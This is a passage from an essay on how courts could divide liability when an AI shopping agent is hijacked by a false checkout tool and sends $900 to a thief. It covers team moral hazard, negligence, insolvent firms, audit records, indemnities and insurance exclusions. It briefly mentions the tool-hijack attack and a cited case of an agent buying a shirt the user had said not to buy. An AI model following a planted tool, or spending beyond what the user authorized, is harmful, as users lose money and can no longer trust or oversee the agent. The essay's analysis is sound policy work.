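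### How sharing the loss weakens the incentive to prevent it

If a rule makes a company pay only part of a loss, the company gets only part of the benefit of preventing it. In the invented example, the vendor's payment check costs $20,000 a year and prevents $63,000 of theft. A vendor that bears a quarter of all losses would save only $15,750 by running the check, so it doesn't run the check. The check saves the vendor money only if the vendor bears more than about 32% of the losses ($20,000 divided by $63,000).

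Whether the vendor buys the check can therefore depend on how much fault the jury assigns to the fraudster. When the vendor bears 40% of the fault, the check saves it $25,200 in liability, so it buys the check. If juries assign more fault to the fraudster but still hold the vendor four times as much at fault as the shop, the vendor's share falls below 32% once the fraudster's passes about 60%. The check then costs the vendor more than it saves. At the 85% that the Nebraska trial court assigned to the murderers, the vendor would save only $7,560. If only 60 of every 100 victims claim, the vendor must bear about 53% of each claim for the check to be worth buying.

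Raising the vendor's share fixes this when only the vendor ought to take care, but not when two companies should. In the earlier even mix of persuasion and tool substitution, total costs were lowest when the vendor and the shop both acted. If the shop is already taking care, the vendor's $20,000 check prevents a further $22,950 of theft, so the vendor has to bear at least 87% of the losses for the check to save it money. If the vendor is already taking care, the shop's $15,000 precaution prevents a further $36,450, so the shop has to bear at least 41%. Those shares add up to 128%, so no fixed split of the loss can give both companies enough reason to act.

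Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general version of this. In his model, several people work on a joint product, and only the total output is visible, not what each person contributed. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in full. Let x be the value of the output, a the effort of one member, v(a) the cost of that effort to the member, and s(x) the member's share of the output. The best level of effort for the team as a whole is where a little more effort adds exactly as much value as it costs:

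dx/da = dv/da

But the member compares the cost with what they personally receive, and so stops where

(ds/dx) × (dx/da) = dv/da

The two agree only if ds/dx equals 1, which means the member keeps all of the last dollar they produce. This would have to hold for every member, but the same dollar can't go in full to two people. Border points out that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules, then proves the same result for all sharing rules. If output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each member from slacking. Those cuts add up to more than the lost output.

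Prevented losses work like output here. If a court sees only that thieves took $900, and divides exactly $900 among the companies, it can't make each of them face the full cost of its own carelessness. (The theorem assumes that effort can vary by small degrees. With yes-or-no precautions, a split sometimes works, as it does when only the vendor needs to act.)

One solution is to collect more than the loss. In Border's version, the team members all get a bonus if output reaches the target, and otherwise nobody in the team gets any of the output. For hijackings, this would mean charging the vendor and the shop $900 each for every theft, giving the user $900 and keeping the rest as a fine. In the mixed example, both companies would then take care. But together they would pay $35,100 a year for thefts that cost users $17,550, and no American court would award such damages under ordinary negligence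 law. The companies would also have a strong reason to hide thefts.

### Why a negligence standard helps

Courts can also avoid the theorem's result by considering more than the total loss. Under a negligence rule, they examine what each company did, and a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. A vendor that would bear a quarter of the fault for skipping the $20,000 check therefore buys it, because otherwise it would owe a quarter of all $90,000 in thefts, or $22,500. But if more than one victim in nine fails to sue, skipping the check costs the vendor less than buying it.

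Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, find that joint liability makes a negligence rule better at getting companies to take care. In their model, two companies dump waste in the same landfill, which may later leak, and each additional load does more damage than the last. Suppose courts set the standard of care at the right level and both companies can pay. Under negligence with joint and several liability, if one company is careful, the other would have to pay for all the extra damage caused by its own carelessness, so it is careful too. Nor can both gain by being careless, since together they would owe more than they saved.

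Under several liability, by contrast, a careless company in the model pays only in proportion to its waste. The victim bears the careful company's share, because that company owes nothing. Modern juries divide the loss by fault rather than waste, so they would assign a careful company no share. In a hijacking, however, the fraudster's share goes unpaid, which again makes carelessness cheaper for the vendor.

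The choice between joint liability and several liability matters much less under strict liability, as long as everyone can pay. Under either rule, the victim recovers the full loss and both companies dump too much. As in Holmstrom's problem, each company pays for only part of the extra damage it causes, and the other pays for the rest.

### Companies that can't pay

Many toolmakers are lone programmers or start-ups. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses cases where people who may cause harm own less than the harm would cost. Suppose a toolmaker has $10,000, and its tool has a 1% chance each year of letting a thief steal $1 million from users. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, and a $1,000 fix would remove the danger. But the toolmaker can't lose more than its $10,000, however high the damages, so its own expected loss is only $100 a year and it leaves the flaw alone.

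*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes between people who can't pay and people who can't be found, two problems that economists had often treated as one. The distinction suggests different remedies for tools. A directory could check the identity of everyone who lists a tool, which would help victims recover money from a fraudster who has it. Identity checks wouldn't help if the tool came from an honest programmer with no money, but requiring insurance would.

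One company's inability to pay can also lead another to take less care, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Suppose strict liability applies, the shop and the fraudster can't pay, and the vendor has $40,000. Under joint liability, the vendor would owe $90,000 without the payment check, so it would lose its $40,000. With the check, it would spend $20,000 and still owe $27,000, which is more than it has left. It goes bankrupt either way, so it has no financial reason to buy the check. If it owed only half of each loss, the check and its share of the remaining claims would total $33,500. It could pay that and stay solvent, so it would buy the check.

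On these figures, joint liability influences a vendor only if it has more than $47,000, while liability for a half share influences it only if it has more than $33,500. Between those amounts, the half-share rule prevents more theft. Above $47,000, the vendor runs the check under either rule, and joint liability also protects the user. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better at deterring carelessness once some defendants can't pay, and that this also holds under negligence.

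Lawmakers could require companies to hold a minimum amount of money or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either rule can keep out people with little money whose work would have been worth the risk. Shavell also finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, since it can charge careless customers more. When the insurer can't tell, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, because the customer no longer pays for accidents. An insurer could fairly easily confirm that a vendor compares every payment with the user's request, but it would have more trouble judging whether a hobbyist's tool is secure.

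Another option is to hold the larger company responsible for the smaller one. A standard result in economics is that it doesn't matter how a regulator divides a penalty between a firm and the people working for it, because they can adjust their contract to compensate. Pommey (2026) shows that this result fails when the parties can't pay in full, and that the best rule may put the entire penalty on the party that hired the other. A vendor that commissions a tool from a small developer is the hiring party, and it can inspect the work, withhold payment or choose someone else.

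### Whether every claim will go to the richest firm

Joint liability lets the victim choose whom to sue, and the obvious choice is the company with the most money, which in the kettle case is probably the model developer. If a jury found the developer 1% at fault, a user in a state with pure joint liability could make it pay $900 for a theft that the vendor could have stopped far more cheaply. *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, by the law firm Kennedys, gives the usual defence that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is more unfair than burdening a defendant who did little wrong but can afford it.

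Kornhauser and Revesz show that joint liability can make the defendant less at fault pay a disproportionate share, even when every defendant can pay. Suppose a victim loses $100, one defendant is 25% at fault and the other 75%, and the victim has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. Sometimes the victim wins only against the defendant less at fault, which then pays the full $100. On average, that defendant pays $31.25 and the other pays $43.75, although the other is three times as much at fault. Kornhauser and Revesz also find that, contrary to the common belief that joint liability puts the whole shortfall on the solvent defendant, victims usually bear some of it when one defendant can't pay, because a victim may win only against that defendant or may settle for less.

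Contribution answers much of the objection when the vendor can pay. The developer pays $900 and recovers $891 from the vendor (if nobody else is at fault and the fraudster is left out), so the vendor keeps nearly all of its incentive to check payments. If the vendor is bankrupt, the developer bears the whole $900. This can be defended because the developer has a contract with the vendor and could refuse to supply its model to vendors that let agents spend money without a payment check. A shop has no such influence over the vendors whose agents visit it, so the objection is much stronger when the richest party is a large retailer.

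### The records needed to divide fault

A jury can't sensibly assign percentages unless someone can show what happened on the page. These are the main records that would settle the kettle case.

| What the court needs to know | Record | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Which script registered `checkout`, and when | Log of tool registrations, with the origin of each script | Browser maker |
| What the agent read and did | The tool list, each call and each reply | Agent vendor |
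| What the user asked for and approved | The original request and every approval screen | Agent vendor |
| Whether the shop had checked the script | List of approved scripts and their fingerprints | Shop |
| Where the money went | Payment record | Bank |

No single company holds all of this. Fortune describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the vendor's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows a charge. All three may be accurate, yet none connects the charge with the instruction. The article proposes records that link the user, the agent and the task, follow the transaction from company to company, and show whether they were later altered.

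Surapani and colleagues distinguish two histories that such records need to preserve. The first is how authority passed from the user to the vendor, the agent and the tool, which a court needs to know to decide whether the payment exceeded what the user had allowed. The second is where information came from. It would show that the demand for $900 came from the false tool and not from the user, and a court needs it to decide whose carelessness let the demand in. Their survey finds that few documented systems reliably make an agent's actions traceable to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and allow them to be challenged afterwards.

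Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides part of the record of who authorized what. Its "mandates" are digitally signed records of what the user told the agent to buy or approved at the checkout. Suppose the user signed a mandate for one kettle at up to $80. A $900 payment without a matching mandate would be strong evidence against whichever company sent it through. If the thief got the user to sign for $900, the mandate would prove that the user approved the payment, but it wouldn't show whether the user understood it or which script had registered the false tool. The existing rules on cards, bank accounts and negligence would still decide who pays.

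A vendor may prefer to keep poor records if good ones would prove its carelessness. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence it should have kept, but they don't generally punish it for never having created any. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would require certain agents to record their actions in real time and would direct the government's standards institute to identify or develop technical standards. As Fortune notes, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies. The EU directive puts more pressure on vendors because, under the Council of the European Union's text, courts presume a product is defective if the law requires it to keep logs and it can't.

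### Indemnities between companies

Companies can agree by contract in advance how to divide a loss. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer explain that contribution shares a liability, while indemnity moves all of it to someone else. For example, a subcontractor may promise to cover every claim against the main builder that arises from the subcontractor's work. The kettle shop could demand the same promise from its script supplier. If the shop then had to pay $180, it could recover it from the supplier, whose systems the thief broke into. This would give the supplier a reason to secure those systems.

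An indemnity between companies doesn't reduce what the user can claim, and it's worth only as much as the company that gave it can pay. If a small script supplier has promised to indemnify a thousand shops, one attack on all of them will bankrupt it, and the shops will bear their own losses. A large model developer can also use its bargaining power to make a start-up vendor promise to cover claims about the vendor's agent. That puts the cost on the party that can take precautions most cheaply but is least able to pay. Developers' own indemnities to business customers tend to cover copyright claims over a model's output, so they wouldn't help a vendor whose agent sent money to a thief.

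Without a contract, the vendor and the shop owe each other no indemnity and depend on contribution, which Indiana and Alabama largely deny them.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Insurance could turn an unpredictable $90 million claim into a yearly premium, and a vendor that checked payments could get a lower one. But some insurers are moving to limit cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest applies to general liability policies, which most businesses carry, and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes only cover for defamation and similar wrongs. An agent built on a language model probably falls within these exclusions, because the model generates text.

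The exclusions would hardly affect the kettle theft, because general liability policies cover damage to physical property and wouldn't pay for stolen money anyway. They could matter if a hijacked agent switched off a freezer or a heating system. A vendor facing claims for stolen money would claim on its professional liability policy, which covers financial losses that a company's services cause its customers. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for such policies that applies to any use, development or deployment of AI.

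Insurers choose whether to add these AI exclusions, so a vendor may still find cover, perhaps at a higher price or from a specialist. Insurers' caution is understandable because one new attack could bring claims from many customers on the same day, and they lack figures on how often hijackings happen. If lawmakers made insurance compulsory while most insurers excluded AI, small vendors and toolmakers would have to leave the market, even those with safe products.
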